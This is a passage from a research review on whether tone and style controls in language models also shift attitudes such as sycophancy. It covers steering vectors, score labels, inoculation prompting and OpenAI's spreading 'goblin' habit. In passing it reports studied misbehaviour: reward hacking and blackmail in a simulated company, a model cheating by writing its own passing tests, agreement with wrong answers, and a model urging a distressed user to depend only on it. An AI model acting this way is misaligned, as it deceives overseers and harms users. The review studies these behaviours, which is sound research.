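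### Adding a tone and measuring an attitude

A cosine describes only the geometry, so the more direct test is to steer the model with a tone vector and score an attitude. Ogasawara and colleagues tested this with two sets of two-choice questions. One set offered a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer, and the other offered a very warm and a very cold answer with the same substance. The table shows how often the model assigned the higher probability to the sycophantic or the warm choice.

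| Steering | Sycophantic choice | Warm choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Add warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Subtract sycophancy and add warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector made the model much colder, so the attitude vector changed the tone. It is harder to tell whether the tone vector changed the attitude. Adding the warmth vector to the unmodified model didn't increase sycophancy, but sycophancy had little room to rise above 85%, and the vector barely increased warmth either.

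Sycophancy had more room to rise in the last two rows, where it had already been reduced, and adding warmth raised it from 46.0% to 51.5%. The results come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 questions, and with so few, a 5.5-point difference could easily be chance. Subtracting warmth from the unmodified model would be a better test, because its sycophancy had plenty of room to fall.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from a recent large model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. Steering the model towards the happy, loving or calm vectors made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it harsher.

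These vectors capture more than tone, since a loving character in a story also treats people lovingly. Steering with them can improve behaviour as well as worsen it. For example, steering towards calm reduced both reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and blackmail in a simulated company.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors changed the model's stated preferences between pairs of activities. They applied the vectors only while the model processed the descriptions of certain activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise choices, by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. So an emotion vector can change the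 model's evaluations as well as its wording, although here it acted on how the model processed the options and not on its writing style.

Wang and colleagues found that several of the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers concern sarcasm. Steering GPT-4o with the sarcasm and satire feature made it give more factually incorrect answers, while the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without making the answers less accurate. In logs of real chats, the three main sarcasm features responded most strongly to instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. A style request in a prompt can therefore activate features that also affect accuracy.

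Wang and colleagues selected these features because they caused misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show how often tone features cause it. The literal meaning of a sarcastic answer can also be the opposite of its intended meaning, and a grader might mark the answer wrong when a human reader would get the joke.

Steering can also change a model's wording without changing its position. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), the unsteered Gemma 2 27B flattered a user who was arguing as John Locke. With a "Skeptic" vector, it told the user that it "must respectfully disagree". But steering did not change which of two fixed answers the model chose for the same question.

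Nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds a vector for a tone such as warm or formal and then scores a model's positions on political questions. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits, including humorous, sarcastic, impolite and sycophantic, and steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. That is most of what a broader test would need, but they scored each pair only on the two traits being steered. Scoring all 19 traits under each single vector would produce a grid like Cho and colleagues', with vectors in place of adjectives.

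### Why steering doesn't show how a prompt works

A vector can make a model sycophantic even if the model never uses that direction when it follows a prompt, so steering with the vector doesn't show how a prompt makes the model sycophantic.

Very different vectors can have similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any data on sycophancy. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. On average, their reduction in sycophancy was still 68% as large as the sycophancy vector's in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as large in Qwen 3 32B.

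*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports a similar result. Some early vectors could still steer the finished model, despite having cosines as low as about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. Zeng and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique steering vector. So a low cosine between warmth and sycophancy wouldn't prove they are independent, and a successful steering experiment doesn't identify the direction the model normally uses.

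Another reason is that almost any large change to a model's activations may change its behaviour. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen with random vectors, sycophancy fell on average, though the effect varied widely between vectors. The role vectors did only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, so the role vectors' success there is more convincing.

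A vector's name can also be misleading. A "sycophancy" vector, for example, might reduce agreement in general, including agreement with true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction overlapped about equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts (a ratio of 0.94), even though the two sets of activations lie in different parts of the activation space. Kelkar and colleagues checked for this problem on 16 true and false claims. Qwen still gave the correct fact every time under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

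Prompting and steering also succeed at different things. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting, but was 40 to 60 points worse at making a model act as a doctor or as Marie Curie. If a prompt only moved the activations along the same vector, we would expect the two methods to have more similar results.

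Finally, researchers may be able to read information at a place in the model where it has little effect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, reduced sycophancy better than steering the model's other components. A direction in the residual stream might therefore be a poor way to control sycophancy even if it is a good way to measure it.

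### What would be better evidence?

A researcher could start by measuring how a style prompt alone changes the model's activations. Xu and Sheng averaged these changes to make their style vectors, so they could compare their "happy" vector directly with a sycophancy vector. The researcher could then compare how far the prompt moves the activations along the sycophancy direction with how far a steering experiment has to move them to change behaviour. If the prompt moves them a hundredth as far, the overlap probably doesn't matter.

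The stronger test is to block that movement. Let w be the sycophancy direction with length 1, and let c be the average value of h · w under a neutral prompt. While the model writes under the warm prompt, the researcher replaces each activation h with:

h′ = h + (c − h · w) w

This resets the component along w to its neutral value and leaves the prompt's other effects in place. If the sycophancy disappears but the warmth remains, the warm prompt caused the sycophancy through w or through something that depends on w.

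The closest evidence comes from experiments by Lu and colleagues, as described by Lambert. They extracted vectors for more than 275 characters and found that these varied most along a line from theatrical figures, such as a bard or a trickster, to analytical ones, such as an engineer or a researcher. The default assistant was at the analytical end. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that end and eventually wrote that it wanted to be the user's only connection. When the researchers capped the drift, the model wrote a warning against isolation instead.

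No one had steered the model away from its usual character in that conversation, so the result shows that its natural movement along the direction mattered. Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in fine-tuned models by subtracting the toxic persona feature. But the drift came from the user's messages, not a style setting. The direction also mixes manner with attitude, since tricksters differ from engineers in both.

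A test with a style prompt would also need controls. One is to reset a random direction by the same amount, which should have little effect. Another is to extract w from one set of questions and test it on a different set, because a vector made from a few examples can reflect quirks of those examples. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) argues that a control for this kind of overfitting is necessary at the sample sizes researchers typically use. It looked for a direction that controls whether a model gives in when a user pushes back, and found none that worked in either model it tested.

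Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm prompt raises the share of false claims a model endorses from 20% to 30%. If resetting w lowers the share to 21% and resetting a random direction leaves it at 30%, most of the side effect depends on w. If the share stays at 30% in both cases, the prompt acts through something other than w, even if adding w to a neutral model makes it sycophantic. If resetting w lowers the share but also makes the answers cold, warmth and agreement share that direction in this model, and resetting w to remove one will also remove some of the other.

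## Does a style trained for one setting stay in that setting?

A style trained for one setting does not always stay in that setting. OpenAI rewarded a playful style under one ChatGPT preset, and a verbal habit that came with it also became more common in answers without the preset. In other experiments, trained habits have stayed almost entirely with the prompt used in training. Habits seem more likely to stay with that prompt if it asks for them or is very different from the model's default prompt.

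Developers can train a model to respond to a particular setting, and they were doing this before ChatGPT existed.

### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model on texts labelled with codes for their sources, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Each code worked as a control token because the model learned P(text | code), the probability of a text given its code.

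The codes affected the text's stance as well as its style. When the researchers gave the model the opening "Anarchism is" with the Wikipedia code, it continued with a definition of a political philosophy. With the Books code, it argued for anarchism, calling it "the only true and practical form of Socialism".

That makes sense, because a code for a source stands for everything that source's texts have in common. Encyclopedias describe political movements, while many old political books promote them. The researchers chose these single examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often a code changed the stance. But Keskar and colleagues warn that the model depends on the cultural associations in its sources.

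### Scores written into the prompt

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used scores for individual traits as the codes. They wanted users to have control over traits that ordinary training on human ratings fixes in advance. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, applied the method in four steps:

1. About 200 people rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
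2. The researchers trained a model to predict these five scores, plus scores for quality, creativity, humor and toxicity from an existing collection called Open Assistant.
3. They used this model to score the answers in Open Assistant.
4. They wrote each answer's scores into its prompt and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to produce the answer.

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes software for this kind of training, gives "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0" as an example of the scores in a prompt. After training, the user writes the scores they want into the prompt. The model has learned what a request like "humor: 3" means from thousands of scored examples.

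Some style settings worked better than others. Turning up verbosity increased the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level by only 0.6 of a school grade. The higher complexity setting also changed the content. With low complexity, the model explained gravity as a force that pulls things together, and with high complexity it added the curvature of spacetime. This change was part of the request, because the raters' guidelines defined a highly complex answer as one that an expert could have written.

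The method didn't enforce the requested scores, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced a revised version in *HelpSteer2*. The original format is still used for comparison. For example, *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tunes one of its baseline models on prompts that list attributes and their levels.

### Why one dial can move another

The two HelpSteer papers report how strongly each label correlated with helpfulness in the human ratings.

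| Label | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |

If a developer trains a model on the first set of ratings but includes only the helpfulness score in the prompt, the model will learn to produce whatever helpful answers in the data have in common. In a straight-line fit, answers rated one point higher on helpfulness are on average 0.86 points higher on correctness and 0.24 points higher on verbosity. So raising the helpfulness setting would also make answers slightly longer.

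A model can learn to control each trait separately if the prompt includes every label and the data contain enough examples of each combination. Among answers with the same helpfulness score, verbosity varies about 97% as much as it does overall, so the model can learn from both long and short helpful answers. Correctness varies only about 52% as much as it does overall, and few answers are helpful but incorrect, so the model would have trouble learning to change helpfulness and correctness independently.

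Style labels can't separate a labelled trait from an unlabelled one that tends to occur with it. If the longer answers in the training data are also warmer, for instance, raising the verbosity setting will probably increase warmth too, and without a warmth label there is no setting to lower it.

These links also depend on which answers the researchers collect. The answers in HelpSteer2 came mostly from stronger models than those in HelpSteer and were three times as long on average, and verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness. A developer may therefore be able to weaken an unwanted link by choosing different examples.

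The figures are only a rough guide to how the style settings affect answers. They come from human ratings, while the Llama model was trained on predicted scores for a different set of answers, where the correlations may differ. They also show only how each label correlates with helpfulness, not whether raising the verbosity setting would increase complexity.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model without the verbosity label, its TruthfulQA score fell from 0.561 to 0.522. Leaving out the correctness label lowered it only to 0.547. A label for wording can apparently affect accuracy, but the paper gives only one result for each version, so the difference could be noise.

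### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a style that spread beyond the setting it was meant for. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the chatbot's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to a preset called Nerdy.

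The preset's system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It instructed the model to be enthusiastic about science and critical thinking and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention goblins or any other creatures.

OpenAI trained this style with reinforcement learning, using a reward for answers that sounded suitably nerdy. It applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It later compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

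That percentage measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. But even a weak preference can have a large effect if training reinforces it many times. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 10%. After 50 rounds, the odds are 117 times as high, and about one answer in ten mentions a goblin.

OpenAI also tracked the two words throughout training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, even though the reward applied to only one.

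### Why the concentration doesn't show the spread

Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives the rate for each group compared with the overall average:

Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 = 78

On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses, which is good evidence of a link between goblins and the preset. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, which could explain some of the link, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 78.

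It doesn't show that the habit spread to other settings. The table uses invented rates to show why.

| Situation | Mentions per 10,000 Nerdy responses | Mentions per 10,000 other responses | Nerdy's share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78 | 1 | 66.7% |
| After training, without spread | 780 | 1 | 95.2% |
| After training, with proportional spread | 780 | 10 | 66.7% |

If mentions become ten times as common in every setting, Nerdy's share of them stays the same. A single measurement of that share therefore can't show whether the habit has spread or was always there at a lower level.

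OpenAI's comparison during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, is the one that can show the spread. Its result resembles the last row. Mentions of goblins could still be far rarer without the prompt, because a tenfold increase from a very low rate is still low.

Even this comparison doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward caused the increase elsewhere, because another part of the same training might also have favoured creatures. The best test would be to train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still became more common. OpenAI reports no such test, and says only that its evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

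OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If people who had used Nerdy switched to other presets, we would expect mentions to fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model's weights. The drop is therefore more evidence that the mentions were linked to the preset, but it gives little evidence of whether they spread to other settings.

GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy preset, so users choosing the preset can't explain why it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit could have come from the reward itself or from examples written by earlier models.

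### How reused answers can spread a habit

Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant.

OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop. Playful answers get higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of those answers become examples for fine-tuning. Training on these examples makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

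The loop can carry a habit into other settings if the fine-tuning examples no longer include their original prompts. Suppose 10% of the examples are Nerdy responses and the rest are not. At the rates in the first row of the table, the mixture would contain 0.1 × 78 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.7 mentions of goblins per 10,000 examples. A model that learned to imitate this mixture without the Nerdy prompt would mention goblins nearly nine times as often as before.

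OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused answers kept the Nerdy prompt. If they did, the model could have learned to associate the goblins with that prompt, and we would expect them to spread less to other settings.

Imitation alone also can't keep increasing the habit. A model that accurately copies data with 8.7 goblin mentions per 10,000 answers will mention goblins at about the same rate. The rate will keep growing only if something in training, such as the original reward or a preference for the livelier of two answers, favours answers with goblins.

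To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes this instruction, which bans talk of animals and creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

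All of this concerns a habit of wording, since calling a software bug a goblin doesn't take a position on anything. OpenAI doesn't report that the Nerdy reward changed the model's opinions or made it agree with users more. The enthusiasm for critical thinking that the Nerdy prompt calls for is closer to an attitude, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it spread. OpenAI also analysed its own data and published mostly relative figures, so outsiders can't check the result or tell how often the model mentioned goblins.

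### Asking for a trait to keep it from spreading

Experiments on "inoculation prompting" had a different result. The method is to request an unwanted trait during training, then remove the request when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. They trained another copy on the same answers, but with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, this copy answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt was for capitals instead, the model learned to use Spanish without capitals.

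Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising, so that training has less to change. The loss for an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model has a 0.01% chance of answering in Spanish under a neutral prompt and a 99% chance when the prompt asks for Spanish. The choice of language then adds about 9.2 to the loss without the request but only about 0.01 with it, so with the request the model has very little left to learn about using Spanish.

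To test this explanation, the researchers first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. This suggests that the prompt's effect depends on what it leads the model to expect, and that it doesn't have to name the trait. The approach worked less well with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

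In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings. Prompts that brought out a behaviour more strongly before training usually did more to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined.

This could limit the method's use for harmful behaviour, because a model may refuse the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment. Style should be easier to bring out, since most models will readily write playfully or formally.

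In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues measured style and attitude separately. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the model praised the user and confirmed the answer. They then tested whether it would also confirm wrong answers. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to behave as if the user was correct reduced this sycophancy. Instructions to praise the user reduced the amount of praise, but most of them left sycophancy unchanged or increased it.

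The method kept out the flattering tone but not the agreement that came with it in the examples. This fits the finding in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that the vectors for praise and unwarranted agreement are nearly at right angles. The method was also sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

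Asking for a trait in the prompt may limit how far it spreads, but the Nerdy prompt didn't stop the goblins from spreading. One possible reason is that it asked for playfulness but apparently not for goblins, so each goblin was still somewhat surprising. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt had to describe the unwanted behaviour to work. In their experiments with insecure code, a similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws had no protective effect. The Nerdy prompt might have limited the spread of general playfulness better than that of the goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report on this.

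The training methods also differed. Both inoculation studies used fine-tuning on fixed examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which new habits can emerge and be rewarded.

### What keeps a trained style in its setting?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblins in small models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each copy. Then they measured how far the habit had spread:

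narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In an experiment with three other training prompts, the average rates were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. How far a habit spreads to other prompts can therefore vary widely, even with the same kind of training.

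Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt resembles the default, training changes this shared behaviour, so the trained style also appears under other prompts. If the training prompt is very different, training mostly changes how the model responds to that prompt.

They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours and 15 training prompts. Before training, they measured the distance between the model's average activations under each prompt and under its default prompt. When the distance was greater, the behaviour tended to stay more confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The distance helps predict which of two prompts will confine a behaviour better, but not how often the behaviour will appear under other prompts.

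Earlier training also affected how far the style spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and it then mentioned them in 46.4% of its answers under the other test prompts. Further goblin training under a distinctive prompt raised this to 68.0%. When a model without the earlier training went through only the second stage, it mentioned goblins in just 0.4% of its answers under the other prompts. A company that trains one model in many stages may therefore see a style spread more than a single experiment would predict.

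One of the training prompts was almost identical to the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In a fresh model trained with it, the goblin habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. So the wording of that opening doesn't explain why the habit spread in ChatGPT. The cause could be the reinforcement learning, the earlier stages of training, the reused answers or a combination of these.

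Zhao and colleagues found that a habit learned through reinforcement learning can also spread widely. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it write its own passing test. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, which described it as an expert programmer, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. The programmer prompt may have been close to the model's default for these tasks, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the reason the habit spread.

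Inoculation prompting was only partly effective here. After training with a prompt that described the loophole and encouraged its use, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of answers under the four test prompts.

The goblins were also easier to confine to one setting than behaviours closer to an attitude. The table compares three kinds of training in models without the earlier training stage. Each kind used the same three distinctive prompts.

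| Trained behaviour | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Cheating on programming tests | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| Confirming a wrong maths answer | 67.1% | 46.1% |

The original model might already have agreed with some mistakes, so the training may not have caused all of the wrong confirmations. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a tendency to agree with users has stayed in its setting just because a verbal habit has.

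Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt. With this penalty, Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under "You are a helpful assistant", but the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mixing in the original model's default answers worked about as well. Those answers provide a contrast, like the modern bird names that helped Clarke and colleagues' model associate the 19th century only with Michael.

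A trait that seems confined to one prompt can appear under similar ones. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25.0% when the prompt asked it to fill in a code template. Models trained with inoculation prompts also misbehaved under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring back the misalignment. A developer who trains a style for one preset therefore needs to test it under similar presets as well as the default.

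## Can a style be set without moving anything else?

No method tested so far can reliably set a style without changing some other trait. Researchers can often correct a particular side effect, and adding a few words to the prompt works about as well as retraining the model. But the correction usually weakens the requested style, and few studies check whether it changes other traits.

### Adding "but professional"

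Cho and colleagues tried four ways to repair the 16 side effects they had retested, such as friendly answers seeming less professional.

Researchers tested ways to stop a style setting from changing other traits. When a request for friendliness made the model less professional, the simplest method was to change the prompt to "Please be friendly but professional". If a setting had strengthened an unrequested trait, they wrote "but not" instead of "but". The second method, activation steering, kept the original prompt and added a vector for professionalism at one layer of the model.

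The other two methods changed the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 4,800 answers written with the longer prompt, but each answer was paired with only the shorter one. It could then learn to respond to "be friendly" as if it meant "be friendly but professional".

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same message. Here the preferred answer came from the longer prompt and the rejected answer from the shorter one. If P is the model's current probability for an answer and P₀ is its probability before training, DPO increases this quantity:

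ln [P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)] − ln [P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected)]

The table shows how each repair changed the win rates against neutral answers, in percentage points. The last two columns count the side effects where the target style fell below neutral and those where the side trait ended on the desired side of 50%. Only the prompt repair covers all 16 side effects, because the other methods need access to the model's weights.

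| Repair | Target style | Side trait | Target style lost | Side trait repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Activation steering | −21.9 | +19.2 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −22.1 | +26.6 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

DPO had the largest average gain, but it was erratic. With a friendly prompt, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's win rate on professionalism from 15% to 89%, but Gemma 4 31B's only from 16% to 17%. In 7 of 12 cases, the model showed less of the requested style than it did without the request.

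One likely reason is that every rejected answer was ordinary and friendly. DPO can increase the quantity above by making such answers less likely, even if the preferred answers become no more likely. Fine-tuning doesn't push the model away from anything in this way, though it also reduced the target style by 22.1 points.

The aim was to undo a side effect, so a larger gain isn't always better. On the test messages, the 16 side traits started about 16 points from neutral on average. The longer prompt moved them by 28.5 points, so it typically overshot. For example, "professional" lowered Qwen3.5-9B's win rate on friendliness to 40%. A perfect repair would have restored it to 50%, but the longer prompt raised it to 73% and DPO to 96%. The table counts both as successes.

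How much of the requested style is lost also depends on the pair of traits. Llama-3.1-8B's curious answers had become less informative, and the longer prompt reduced their win rate on curiosity from 87% to 67%. The other three methods reduced it to slightly below 50%. But making Gemma 4 E4B's expert answers more efficient did not reduce their win rate on expertise, which rose from 60% to 61% with the longer prompt and to 71% with DPO.

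With the longer prompt, Gemma 4 E4B's friendly answers had direct help and concrete details in place of some of the strongest warm words, such as "wonderful" and "fun". Answers without those words tended to seem more professional and less friendly, apparently because the same words affected both traits.

Cho and colleagues scored each repair on only the target style and one side trait, so we don't know whether "friendly but professional" also changed the other eleven traits.

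### Trying again, or training on the error

Chang and colleagues tested fixes for rewriting tasks, where formulas measure every attribute. They first tried more detailed prompts, including instructions on how to make a text more formal, a request to explain the edits, and an instruction to change nothing else. Some prompts brought Llama-3.1-8B closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, but much of the change was still in the wrong direction.

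Another approach, called best-of-N sampling, is to generate several rewrites and keep the one closest to the target. With four attempts, the small model had a median steering error (the distance from the requested text) of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. So the model can write texts with fewer side effects but rarely does so on the first try. Doubling the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains required many more attempts.

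This method also needs a reliable way to choose the best answer. Formulas can score answers for reading difficulty and formality, but choosing one that is warm without being too agreeable requires a judge that can tell those traits apart.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to reduce its steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request was to change only one. In this test, unlike in their main one, orthogonality directly reflects unrequested changes in the other attribute. The table gives averages over 1,024 rewrites of texts held back from training.

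| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training reduced the average error by 60%, but all of the improvement came from the model making more of the requested change. Average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

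The original model's average of 0.147 is partly misleading because the model copied the source text in 13.2% of cases. If we count each copy as having no side effects, the average for its remaining rewrites is 0.147 ÷ 0.868 = 0.169. The trained model stopped copying, and its average of 0.160 is about the same. Training therefore didn't clearly make side effects worse, but it didn't remove them.

The last row shows the problem with rewarding a model only for avoiding side effects. That version almost never changed the wrong attribute, but it missed the requested change by more than if it had left the text alone, which would give a miscalibration of 1.

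Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes at once. Before training, the orthogonality score (lower is better) was 0.216 for changes that usually go together, such as harder and more formal, and 0.330 for changes that don't. After training, the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap almost closed, mainly because the first score got worse, while the second barely improved. Chang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the smaller gap as better independent control.

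### Steering several traits at once

To make an answer warm but not sycophantic with activation steering, a developer can add one vector and subtract another, but this works poorly when the two changes partly cancel. Adding two vectors can cause the same problem. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45. If both have length 1, adding them moves the activation only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 units in each direction, so each trait gets about half the intended push.

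Ogasawara and colleagues tried to keep one trait from moving another by giving each its own coordinate and setting the coordinates separately. When they subtracted sycophancy and added warmth this way, Llama 2 7B chose the warm answer 43.0% of the time, up from 30.0% with ordinary steering, and was no more sycophantic. Without any steering, however, it chose the warm answer 61.5% of the time.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) rotates the activation instead of adding vectors to it. It first finds a subspace, a small set of directions that contains all the requested traits. For each token, it checks whether the activation points away from any of these traits. If so, it rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards those traits, giving more weight to the ones the activation points furthest away from. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

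For example, suppose an activation is (−3, −4, 5), where the first two numbers measure two requested traits and the third measures something else. The first two numbers are both negative, so the method turns (−3, −4) around to (3, 4), which gives (3, 4, 5). The activation's length stays the same, which helps keep the text coherent. An optional step adds a small push towards traits that are still weak.

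The main tests used conversational tones and five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. When steering Llama-3.2-3B towards two of the five traits, ORBIT raised the average score from 1.76 to 4.03 out of 10, whereas adding vectors raised it only to 2.50.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use a small neural network that learns to recognise several traits from the model's activations. To steer, they calculate which small change to the activation would most increase the network's scores for the requested traits and reduce its scores for traits to avoid:

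new activation = activation − α × gradient of the loss

The loss is low when the requested traits score highly and the traits to avoid don't. The best direction can differ from one activation to another, whereas an ordinary steering vector always points the same way. But the method avoids only the traits a developer lists.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep the vectors fixed but learn how strongly to apply them. At each layer, a gate calculates the strength α for a trait's vector from the current activation h:

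α = w · h + b

Training adjusts only w and b. Gurgurov and colleagues train the gates for all the requested traits together, so each gate can learn to compensate for the others. They tested this on nine models with 126 language-behaviour pairs, such as formal answers in Polish. The jointly trained gates scored 82.5 on average, prompting scored 72.4, and constant vectors scored 49.6. Their versions of ORBIT and the neural-network method scored 48.2 and 43.2, well below prompting, which needs no training or access to the weights.

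The main tests of these last three methods score the requested traits, whether the text is coherent or relevant, and some general abilities. The ability tests can show a loss, as in two Llama models whose accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with Gurgurov and colleagues' joint gates. But the tests don't measure other traits, so a model could pass all of them while becoming more flattering or less willing to correct a user.

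### What happens to the other traits

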